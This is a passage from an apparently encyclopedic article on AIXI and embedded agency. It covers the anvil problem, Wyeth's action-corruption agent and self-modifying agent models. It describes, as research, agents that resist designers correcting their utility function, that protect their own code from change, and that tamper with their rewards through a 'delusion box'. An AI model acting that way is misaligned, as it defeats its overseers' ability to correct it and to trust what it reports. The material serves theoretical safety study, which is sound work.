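Other commenters argued that the fault was in the robot's wiring. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs one part to compute AIXItl's output and another to turn that output into action. One commenter called the second part a router. AIXItl's definition doesn't describe the router. If the router couldn't pass on the command "move right", Rob would lose whatever program it ran, and nobody would blame the program. On this view, a router that lets AIXItl write only to register 2 is a bad router for the Precommitment game.

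Soares answered that his argument was about the claim that AIXItl is better than any other program within its limits, and that this claim fails for an AIXItl inside the world, whichever router is used. The restricted router makes the comparison easy, because the hand-written program and AIXItl run on the same machine and only one of them gets the $100. However, the hand-written program can reach registers that the router keeps from AIXItl. Giving AIXItl the same access requires choosing what its actions are and what happens to its own code afterwards, and Hutter's definition doesn't specify either.

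### Whether the game is fair

Soares acknowledged that one can always invent a game that punishes a particular agent. If a robot paid $100 to every program except AIXItl, AIXItl's failure to win the money would not be evidence about its intelligence. Soares argued that Omega applies the same test to every robot instead of singling out AIXItl, and that any program that can rewrite its registers can pass.

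Omega also has a reason to test the form of the code, which is evidence about behaviour. Omega can't simulate the robots, and one that intends to keep its promise may look the same until the third turn as one that intends to break it. But the required registers are easy to read, and a robot that has them will drop its cargo. A robot that paid only programs with an even number of instructions would also reward the form of code, but without a comparable reason.

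One could still insist that a game is fair only if it gives the same payoff to any two agents that act the same way. Newcomb's problem meets this condition as long as the predictor responds only to the choice it forecasts. The Precommitment game fails it, because AIXItl could issue all the right commands and still not get the $100. HeatingUp also fails it, because two robots that both cooperate get different payoffs if only one of them is hot.

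This standard is reasonable for judging how an agent chooses among the actions it has. AIXItl meets it in the Precommitment game, where it takes the $1 because none of its actions would bring it more. But an engineer deciding what to install on Rob's machine is choosing between programs, and has good reason to count it as a defect in AIXItl that it gets $1 when the other program gets $100.

Another objection was that people would do no better, since no one can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands or stop it from giving off heat by force of will. Soares didn't think human limits justified accepting the same limits in an ideal agent. Another reader pointed out that people have indirect methods. Someone who wanted to prove that they weren't thinking hard could take a sedative or sit in an ice bath, and others could check that they had. These are ordinary actions that change how the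 brain works, much like the virtual AIXItl's program-writing actions.

One reader objected to calling AIXItl's inability to rewrite itself a failure. The reader compared this to complaining that a nuclear reactor designed to slow its reaction as it heats up had failed to be a bomb. Although AIXItl would still lose the trade with Omega, the inability might be an advantage for someone who wants a program to stay as its designers wrote it.

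AIXI's defenders can also say that it was never meant to be built inside the world, and that it can instead serve as a standard for how closely a real agent's performance approaches that of an ideal agent outside. Soares replied that the usual measure, which Hutter developed with Shane Legg, also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. Two programs with the same policy would get the same score, even if only one of them could trade with Omega. Soares thought the measure might be adaptable to agents inside the world, but he didn't know how to do this in general, and he expected games that require self-modification to be especially difficult.

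The Precommitment game shows only that one agent fails when it is connected to its world in one particular way. Wyeth later looked for a solid formal proof of the general claim that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but didn't find one. He and Hutter then investigated the claim, and their results support it in some respects and count against it in others.

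## What AIXI can learn about the machine that runs it

AIXI can, for the most part, predict a machine that looks like itself, such as the robot whose camera and arm it uses, because its hypothesis class contains programs that simulate robots and the computers inside them. However, its formula shows that it can't treat a change to that machine as a change to its own future choices. People who say that AIXI can't understand its place in the world often conflate these two abilities.

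Suppose somebody builds a chip that computes AIXI's actions and puts it in a robot. No computable world could contain such a chip, but a very good approximation of AIXI would raise the same questions.

### Future actions in the formula

AIXI's formula sums over each future percept but maximizes over each future action, so it assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in every later cycle. The formula does not sum over the ways the world could make the robot act differently. Fox points out in *Anvil Problem* that AIXI makes this assumption even when damage to its hardware is predictable.

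In an invented example, the robot can collect a reward of 1 now by warming itself at a fire, but the heat will damage its chip. In the next and last cycle, one button gives a reward of 10 and another gives nothing. A damaged chip presses a button at random, so going to the fire has an expected total reward of 1 + 5 = 6, while staying away gives 10. But AIXI's calculation assumes that it will press the better button even if the chip is damaged. It therefore values the fire at 1 + 10 = 11 and staying away at 10, so it goes to the fire.

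AIXI could still get the right answer from a program in which the heat affects the buttons instead of the chip. In this program, each button yields 10 half of the time after a visit to the fire, so AIXI values the fire at 6. One defender of AIXI gave a similar example, in which one action has the effect of another from cycle 718 onwards. Environments that scramble actions in any computable way like this are also in the class. AIXI can therefore represent damage to the chip as a change in what its actions do, but never as a change in which action it chooses. Whether it stays away from the fire depends on whether its experience favours the right program.

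### What AIXI can learn about its body

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the critics' case as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI called Xia. People learn about their own deaths by watching others die, because they think of themselves as one mind among many. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't reason this way because no program in its hypothesis class describes an agent exactly like it.

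A program can describe the robot well without describing AIXI exactly. The camera, the arm and the battery are ordinary objects, and the program can approximate the chip's calculations. A comment on *The Problem with AIXI* reports that Hutter expects AIXI to form such a model by watching itself through its own camera, much as people see their own hand holding the pen when they write. The model would cover all the hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions.

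AIXI can also learn that some kinds of damage are bad for it. Another comment imagines several machines in different places that run a single AIXI and share their data. Whenever one breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. Programs that describe this predict AIXI's percepts better than programs that don't, so AIXI has an ordinary reason to protect the remaining machines.

One participant in these debates had argued at length that AIXI could learn everything about its own embodiment, then found a gap in that argument by tracing a signal through a simulation. The simulation program receives AIXI's action as a voltage on the wire leaving the chip. It computes how the arm moves, how the room changes and what light reaches the camera, then returns the voltage on the wire entering the chip. It never has to simulate how the chip turns the incoming signal into the outgoing one, because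 the next action comes from outside the program.

Xia suggests a scanner that reads the chip's transistors and sends the results to AIXI as percepts. A program would need a model of the chip to predict these readings, so AIXI could learn in detail how the chip works. *The Problem with AIXI* replies that AIXI would remain sure that damage to its memory cells can't corrupt its memories. Soares argued similarly that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code. AIXItl could notice that the code correlates with its reasoning, but it couldn't recognize that the code produces that reasoning.

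Another critic expected AIXI to carefully remove the circuits that choose its actions. In AIXI's model, the parts that deliver rewards and carry actions are vital, but the circuits that choose the actions seem to do nothing useful. They also draw on the same power supply as the vital parts, give off heat and might short-circuit. The critic also expected that if an engineer raised the chip's clock speed, AIXI would wrongly conclude that the world had slowed down.

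Some defenders reply that the mixture must contain any computable way of reasoning correctly about being physical, and that AIXI will come to rely on such a program if it predicts better. Bensinger answers that AIXI favours programs only for predicting percepts, so someone would have to find percepts that only this program could predict by simple means. Even then, AIXI would use only the program's predictions and would still choose its actions with its own formula.

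### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known example of this weakness in 2008. He said that both agents would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads", as Fox quotes him, out of curiosity, because they can't conceive of an outside event changing their own computations.

The standard definition of AIXI includes programs that stop returning percepts, so AIXI can consider an end to its percepts, contrary to what some critics say. It values such an ending as it would an endless run of zero rewards.

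*The Problem with AIXI* makes a better argument, about the weight of these programs. For any program that returns the percepts so far and then a permanent signal for death, there is a simpler one that returns the same percepts and then continues as before. AIXI has never experienced its own destruction, so nothing in its history offsets the simpler program's greater weight. Bensinger compares AIXI to someone who has had a morning of freak accidents with a toaster and must then estimate how likely the universe is to end the next time they try to make toast.

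This argument is weaker against programs that simulate the whole room. Such a program already predicts that the anvil will flatten the chip. Its output afterwards depends on how it reads the percepts off the simulation. A program that looks up the voltage on a particular wire may find no wire and return nothing, while one that looks up the electric field at particular points in space will keep returning numbers from the wreckage. Whether AIXI expects the anvil to be fatal therefore depends on which kind of program is shorter. An AIXI with very low rewards might even drop the anvil because it expected the rewards read from the wreckage to be closer to average.

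Surviving dangerous experiments leads AIXI to underestimate their risk. Suppose it survives ten of them, each with an even chance of destroying it. A program that includes the true risk then has 1/1,024 of its former weight relative to an otherwise identical program in which the experiments are safe. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable world, however risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle goes to zero as its history grows. This applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it can keep believing that a jump would kill it.

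In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes teaching AIXI caution through its rewards. The engineers would lower the reward a little as AIXI lifts the anvil above its head, and reward it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI to expect small, passing punishments, so it might still jump into the volcano in case there is a large reward at the bottom. AIXI would also notice that somebody's hand moves towards a button before each punishment, and might test what happens when nobody is there.

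### Hutter's reply

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil. According to Wyeth, Hutter argued in their conversations that people used to believe in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine, so AIXI's dualism shouldn't do it much harm either.

Critics answer that pain and supervision kept people safe. People who can't feel pain do injure themselves, sometimes fatally. One parent commented on *The Problem with AIXI* that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago without precautions and constant watching. Wyeth agrees that adding pain signals would be sensible. Engineers could connect them to sensors on the robot without first explaining to AIXI what its body is, and AIXI would learn to avoid the signals before learning what they meant.

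Wyeth had a different doubt about Hutter's comparison. People can conclude that thinking is physical when they see that electrodes in a person's brain change the person's behavior. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, until they realized they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

### Two records of the same past

AIXI's definition determines what it does after any history its own choices could produce, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. Wyeth and Hutter mention in a footnote that an optimal policy may ignore the step-by-step formula after such histories. These histories arise as soon as something interferes with the chip and the robot performs a different action from the one the agent chose. Wyeth calls this action corruption.

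The usual extension of AIXI keeps the performed actions in the history and picks the best next action given that history. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a foolish friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, if an electrode makes the robot act foolishly, AIXI takes the foolish actions as given and doesn't need to explain them.

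Wyeth's modified agent ignores the performed actions. Before each choice, it goes back to the first cycle and uses its memory of the percepts to work out what AIXI would have chosen in every cycle since. For a percept sequence $e$, the recomputed actions $a^*(e)$ are

$$a^*(e)_t:=\pi^{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t},\,e_{<t}\big)$$

and the modified agent chooses

$$\pi_{\text{off}}\big(a_{<t},\,e_{<t}\big):=\pi^{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t},\,e_{<t}\big)$$

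The performed actions $a_{<t}$ appear on the left of the second line but not on the right. AIXI must break ties by a fixed rule so that each history has only one recomputed action. Wyeth estimates that the recomputation multiplies the time an approximation needs to settle on its answer by about $t$, but finds that AIXI is no harder to approximate in principle.

The agent no longer remembers what the robot did, but it may be able to see what it did. If the camera shows how the arm moved, the percept includes the performed action. Any difference between that action and the recomputed one is then a fact about the world that the agent's programs have to predict.

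### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth describes the interference with a corruption function $f$. If the agent chooses $a_t$, then $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})$ is the probability that the robot performs $a'_t$ instead, given what it has done and seen so far. A policy $\pi$ that suffers this interference becomes the corrupted policy

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t},e_{<t}):=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t},e_{<t})$$

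One can also leave the policy alone and count the interference as part of the environment. If $\mu$ is the original environment, this gives a new one, $\mu_f$, which takes the agent's chosen actions and corrupts them before they have any effect:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}):=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

Write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the probabilities of complete histories when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. The theorem states that

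$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}\big(a^*(e)_{1:t},e_{1:t}\big)$$

The modified agent with a corrupted chip is as likely to receive any given sequence of percepts as an undamaged AIXI in a world that scrambles its actions. Percepts include rewards, so the two agents have the same expected reward.

The proof uses the fact that the modified agent ignores the performed actions. Its choice in cycle $i$ is therefore always $a^*(e)_i$, and the robot performs $a'_i$ with probability $f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a^*(e)_i,e_{<i})$. Multiplying these probabilities by those of the percepts and summing over all performed actions gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*(e)_{1:t})$, which is the right-hand side.

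A version of the theorem holds for every deterministic policy, including very poor ones, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent learns anything. AIXI learns through its mixture. If $\mu$ is in the hypothesis class and a program can compute $f$, then $\mu_f$ is in the class too, and AIXI can learn about it as it would about any other environment.

### Learning from an electrode

This example adds invented details to Wyeth's informal argument. The robot can raise its arm or rest it. Engineers sometimes pass a weak current through the chip, which forces the arm to rest but does no lasting harm. A lamp lights up beforehand, and the camera shows both the lamp and the arm.

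| Cycle | Lamp | AIXI's own choice | What the camera shows | Action in the usual record | Action in the recomputed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Raise | Arm raised | Raise | Raise |
| 2 | On | Raise | Arm resting | Rest | Raise |
| 3 | Off | Rest | Arm resting | Rest | Rest |
| 4 | On | Raise | Arm resting | Rest | Raise |

In the usual record, the arm does what the action specifies in every cycle, regardless of the current. A program with that one rule fits all the percepts. In the recomputed record, cycle 2 contradicts the rule, so any program that fits the percepts needs an exception. As failures accumulate, a program that makes the exception depend on the current is soon shorter than one that lists every failure separately.

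The engineers then try other harmless kinds of tampering, such as cooling the chip or loosening a connection. As the list grows, the shortest explanation is likely to be the general rule that the arm follows the agent's actions only while the chip works. The agent has also learned from the outside world that anvils crush delicate objects, so it predicts that dropping an anvil on the chip would permanently end its control of the arm.

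Suppose the agent expects a total reward of 500 from the rest of its life. Dropping the anvil would raise this to 505 if it were harmless, because of what the agent would learn, but reduce it to 0 if it destroyed the chip. The agent will not drop the anvil if it thinks the chance of destroying the chip is more than about 1 per cent.

The usual version of AIXI could learn some of this if the engineers cut the cable between the chip and the arm, because its record would contain "raise" while the camera showed the arm resting. It learns nothing from the electrode because the electrode changes the action before AIXI records it. The modified agent should also do better at the nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory. It would recompute that it had planned to behave properly, see that the robot had misbehaved, and learn that its actions are unreliable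 in those rooms.

Programs in which AIXI's actions control the arm, with exceptions for tampering, should gain weight in normal conditions. Every program receives the recomputed actions as inputs, and these match the arm's movements perfectly as long as the chip works. A program might instead predict the arm from the chip alone, since the chip's physics determines what the arm does even when nobody interferes. If such programs dominated, AIXI would conclude that its choices never matter. Wyeth expects them to do badly, because AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics and no program can compute them in general.

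### What the modified agent still lacks

Wyeth's argument about the anvil requires the engineers to tamper with the chip and show the agent the outside world before they give it powerful motors. It also assumes that the agent recomputes its past actions perfectly. A real machine would recompute them on the same chip that the engineers had tampered with, so lasting damage could cause errors in the recomputation too.

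It is less clear whether the agent would seek upgrades. A real approximation of AIXI makes better choices when it has more computing power. It might look back on its earlier choices, count them as corrupted, and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove that any approximation would reason this way. One reader of his argument added that an approximation may be able to predict how it would act with less computing power, but can't predict what a much more capable version of itself would achieve.

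The modification also doesn't link the agent's choice to a predictor that reads its chip. Reading the chip doesn't change what the robot does, so $f$ gives probability 1 to the action the agent chose, and $\mu_f$ is the same as $\mu$. If nothing has ever corrupted the agent's actions, the recomputed record matches the usual one, and the modified agent chooses exactly as AIXI would.

Training with electrodes doesn't supply the link either. The agent learns that the state of the chip can override its choice, but not that the chip produces the choice, because every program in its class still receives the choice as an input. Even if the agent had studied its chip closely enough to predict the result of the predictor's scan, it would take one box only if linked programs had enough weight.

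## Agents whose actions include their next program

AIXI can output any program, including AIXItl's own code, either as one long action or in pieces over several cycles. But nothing in its definition makes that program choose its later actions. Whatever AIXI outputs, its formula still maximizes over every later action as if AIXI itself will choose it.

Several researchers have defined agents that resemble AIXI but choose their next program as part of each action. These agents can rewrite themselves before a predictor reads their code, which changes how much they can earn in Newcomb's problem.

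### How a program can print itself

It might seem that no program could print its own code, because it would have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. Programmers avoid this by using one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as data. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

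A self-printing program stores a text that describes the rest of the program, prints that text once as code, and prints it again as stored data. The text can also describe other tasks, so a programmer can give almost any program the ability to print its own source code.

AIXItl doesn't need the trick to output its own code. In each cycle, it copies the action of one of its candidate programs, which can be up to $l$ bits long. AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithms of its limits, so if $l$ is large, a candidate has room to store AIXItl's code as data. AIXItl would output the code, without having to recognize it as its own, if that candidate had the highest estimate of future reward, perhaps because the environment rewards that exact string.

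AIXI could likewise output the text of its formula, or the code of an approximation.

### Data, successors and replacements

What happens to a program after AIXI outputs it determines whether AIXI can evaluate the consequences:

| What happens to the program | What chooses AIXI's later actions | Can AIXI's formula represent this? |
|---|---|---|
| A screen displays it or a disk stores it | AIXI | Yes |
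| Another machine runs it | AIXI | Yes |
| AIXI's own machine runs it instead of AIXI | The new program | Only as a change in what its later actions do |

In the second case, the other machine is part of the environment, so the programs in AIXI's mixture can simulate it. AIXI could build a robot, try different programs on it and learn which ones bring rewards. If the robot played Newcomb's problem and AIXI received the winnings, AIXI could discover that one-boxing programs earn $1,000,000 and two-boxing programs earn $1,000. AIXI would have sent the robot's program before the predictor read it, so the chronological condition would allow the contents of the box to depend on that program.

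The third case differs because AIXI stops choosing its actions. It can still learn something close to the truth from a program in which its later actions have no effect, but its formula doesn't connect the code it wrote with the actions that follow.

### Letting the environment read the code

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied the third case in a series of papers. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), they considered agents that resemble AIXI but can modify their own code, in environments that can read the code but not change it. They asked whether such agents would accept an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit.

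The LessWrong forum entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, on the condition that it changes itself so that it can only ever take some default action. An agent that maximizes reward should accept if the offer is genuine. If it accepts a false offer, it gets very little reward, because it can no longer act to improve its situation. An environment that can read the agent's code can check that the agent has made the change before giving the reward.

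### Letting the environment rewrite the code

In a companion paper from the same year, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. In each cycle, the agent's action includes a proposal for its next program. The environment receives the proposal and returns the program that will actually run, which may be different. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the action, $o$ the observation and $c$ the program that the environment returns, the value of an action is

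$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid h,a)\,\big[\,w\,u(h')+v\big(h',c(h')\big)\big]$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the new observation, $\rho$ gives the agent's beliefs about the environment, $u$ is the utility of the history, and $w$ is a weight that depends on how far ahead the agent is looking. The initial program picks the action with the highest value.

The last term in Ring and Orseau's formula, $v(h',c(h'))$, supplies the missing rule. It is the value of the action that the new program $c$ will choose, whereas AIXI's formula would have $\max_{a'}v(h',a')$ there, the value of the best next action.

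The new formula corrects AIXI's mistake in the robot and fire example, where AIXI valued the fire at 11 and staying away at 10. Suppose the heat leaves the robot with either a program that presses the right button or a program that presses the wrong button, each with probability one half. The new formula values the fire at 1 + 5 = 6, so the robot stays away.

The agent's program in this model is a finite text, which an imaginary machine with unlimited speed runs from outside the environment. Even an uncomputable agent like AIXI therefore has a description that the environment can read, copy or delete.

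### What different agents do with this power

Ring and Orseau also gave their agents a "delusion box", which runs a program written by the agent to change its observations before they reach it. They first asked what four kinds of agent would do with the box if the environment could not rewrite their code, and then what would happen if it could. They also added an agent that cares only about keeping its original program.

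| Agent | What it values | With the delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets every reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Produces those observations itself | Depends on the goal and the dangers |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes its observations predictable | Tries to survive, but the box blinds it |
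| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses | Doesn't use the box constantly | Protects its code and continues to learn |
| Survival | Keeping its original program | Usually avoids the box | May stop exploring |

They call most of these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have rigorous proofs. For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument compares expected rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average $\bar r$ without the box, the agent will start using the box by the time it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box being real. For an average of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

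The comparison with a survival agent relies on a special case in which the agent can become only one other program, a simpleton that always acts the same way and sets its own reward to 0. An agent that keeps its code can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle, so getting the maximum reward is equivalent to keeping the code. Ring and Orseau show this for an agent that already knows its environment, and consider it reasonable to expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way.

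A goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe to use the box or pursue its goal in the outside world. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it needs to observe the world to avoid threats to its code, but real observations lead to prediction errors. Using the box would prevent those errors but hide the threats.

The survival agent's problem resembles AIXI's in repeated Newcomb. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's program for one cycle whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent believes this strongly enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops deleting its program.

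Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that the agent can't fake knowledge, because it already knows any information it would put into the world itself. He added that the 2011 version worked only in deterministic environments. In others, it might mistake noise for information and watch a badly tuned television forever. He expected a newer version to avoid this.

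### An agent computed by its environment

In Ring and Orseau's 2011 work, an outside machine still ran the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed that machine in several steps.

They began with a program that must work within a time limit and a memory limit. In each cycle, the program $\pi_t$ outputs an action and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will replace it. The successor can be the same program, perhaps with the latest observation written into it as a memory. The value of a program is

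$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big]$$

The first sum averages over the actions and successors that the program might output, and the second over the observations that might follow. In the brackets, $u(h')$ is the utility of the history so far, $\gamma_t$ is its weight, and $V(\pi_{t+1},h')$ is the value of continuing with the successor. The best agent is the initial program within the limits that has the highest value. No algorithm can find this program in general, but the program itself is computable.

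In this version, the environment still responds only to actions and observations, so a predictor can't read the successor. Orseau and Ring next moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can change both. Finally, they let the environment do the agent's computing too. The definition then becomes

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

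The terms have these meanings:

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Orseau and Ring think of $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write.
- $\pi_t$ for later cycles is whatever then occupies the part of the world being tracked, and $\Pi$ is the set of its possible contents. These contents may be longer than $\tilde l$ bits.
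- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of contents before cycle $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes those of cycle $t$.
- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces the contents $\pi_t$ after that sequence.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the sequence, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of cycle $t$. The weights of all cycles add up to one.

The equation has no separate actions or percepts. Memory, thinking, movement and damage are all changes in the world that $\rho$ describes. The equation also has no time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets.

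Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in a cellular automaton, the same kind of world as Botworld. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", remains intact. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, which may require the agent to detect and avoid gliders. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear.

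AIXI's formula maximizes in every cycle, but this agent's formula maximizes only once, over the initial program $\pi_1$. The agent's later behaviour follows from that program and the laws of its world. Orseau and Ring therefore say that only whatever sets the initial program, such as the agent's programmers, exercises "genuine choice". They add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

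In their framework, no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment, because for every agent there is an environment that reads its code, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Orseau told Muehlhauser about a related result from another of their papers. If the environment can read and change the agent's memory, a deterministic policy is not always optimal, whereas AIXI is deterministic and optimal in the framework that separates it from the world.

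### Choosing the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, kept the separate actions and percepts, which allowed them to prove theorems about which agents modify themselves. They write each action as a pair:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\,p_{t+1})$$

The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment, and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will choose the next action. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A policy specifies an action for every history, so an agent can act differently after new experience while still following the same policy.

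The agent chooses a name for its next policy because its actions can't include every policy directly. A policy is a function from histories to actions, and if every policy could be part of an action, there would be more such functions than policies, which is a contradiction. Everitt and colleagues suggest using computer programs as names. Some policies then have no name, including AIXI's, which no program computes. An AIXI that could choose only among programs therefore couldn't choose itself as its successor unless someone added a special name for it.

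A policy that always chooses itself as its successor is non-modifying. If policy names are programs, a program that follows such a policy can use the self-printing trick to output its own code in every cycle.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate an action. Let $h$ be the history, $h'$ the history after the next percept, $u_t$ the agent's current utility function and $\gamma$ a discount factor:

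$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\pi}(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q_t^{\pi}(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad Q_t(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but expects its next action to come from the policy it has just chosen.

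Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see the difference in numbers, suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, that good play earns an average utility of 0.6 per move, and that an agent with the new utility function would play badly and average 0.1 on the original scale. Its next move is the same either way. These invented figures give:

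| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by giving itself the constant utility function. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy $\pi_1$ will only ever change into policies whose actions are just as good by its original standard:

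$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

This holds for every history that the agent's choices can produce. A later policy may act badly after other histories, but the agent never reaches them.

The proof is that if the agent chose a successor that would act worse than the original policy $\pi_1$ after some percept, keeping $\pi_1$ would have had a higher value, so the choice wasn't optimal. This requires the percept probabilities to be the same whichever successor the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues assume this explicitly, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly secure.

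According to Everitt and colleagues, agents built on the assumption that their actions can never affect them are typically ignorant, and AIXI fits this description. The realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function, and it may remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out that it will tamper with its percepts, as the agents with a delusion box do.

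### Rewriting before the predictor reads the code

The following applications of these definitions to Newcomb's problem are inferences, not published results. In cycle 1, the agent waits and names a program, which takes one box or both in cycle 2. The predictor reads the program between the two cycles and fills the opaque box if the program will take only that box. The agent knows all this and doesn't think the contents can change after the reading. Amounts are in dollars and are not discounted.

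| Program named in cycle 1 | Opaque box | What the agent receives | What AIXI's formula would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | Empty | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent does better here by rewriting itself to one-box. Ring and Orseau's formula gives the correct value of 1,000,000 for naming the one-boxing program, because it uses the action that the new program will choose. The realistic agent gets the same figure if its beliefs allow percepts to depend on the code. Even a causal decision theorist would approve of the rewrite, since it causes the predictor to fill the box.

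If AIXI's output in cycle 1 became its next program, AIXI could also choose a one-boxing program, but for a partly mistaken reason. It would expect the program to persuade the predictor that it will take one box, and then expect to take both boxes itself. The mistake matters only if another option is worth between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. For example, AIXI would refuse an offer of $1,000,500 not to play and end up with $1,000,000, while a realistic agent would accept the offer. AIXI could avoid the mistake if its history favoured environment programs in which its later actions have no effect after such a rewrite.

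The reading also means that the theorem about safe modifications does not apply to the realistic agent. Once the box is full, taking both boxes would earn 1,001,000 dollars, so the original policy would take both, but the one-boxing program takes only one. The agent was right to change into this program, even though the program makes a worse choice in cycle 2 by the agent's original standard. The theorem's proof fails here because the choice of successor changes what is in the box.

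Rewriting also works when the boxes are transparent. AIXI always takes both transparent boxes because, under the chronological condition, their visible contents can't depend on its later action. But the contents can depend on a program that the agent output earlier. An agent can therefore output a program that leaves the 1,000 dollars behind whenever it sees the million, and the predictor will fill the box.

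The new program must also keep its promise. In all these models, a program can name a successor of its own, so one that would take one box now might replace itself after the reading. Suppose an extra cycle between the reading and the choice gives it time to do this:

| Program at the time of the reading | Predictor follows every successor | Predictor checks only the current program |
|---|---|---|
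| Takes one box and keeps itself | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Would take one box now, but changes to two-boxing later | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the predictor follows every successor, the simplest winning program prints its own code in the extra cycle and then takes one box. A realistic agent facing the careless predictor would choose the program that changes later. Omega's register test in Soares's Precommitment game prevents such a change by fixing what the machine runs until it has dropped the cargo.

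In Ring and Orseau's model, the environment may also fail to install the new program. If it installs the one-boxing program with probability $s$ and otherwise leaves a two-boxing program in place, rewriting before the predictor reads the program gains an average of $999{,}000\,s$ dollars, so rewriting is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

### Rewriting after the predictor reads the code

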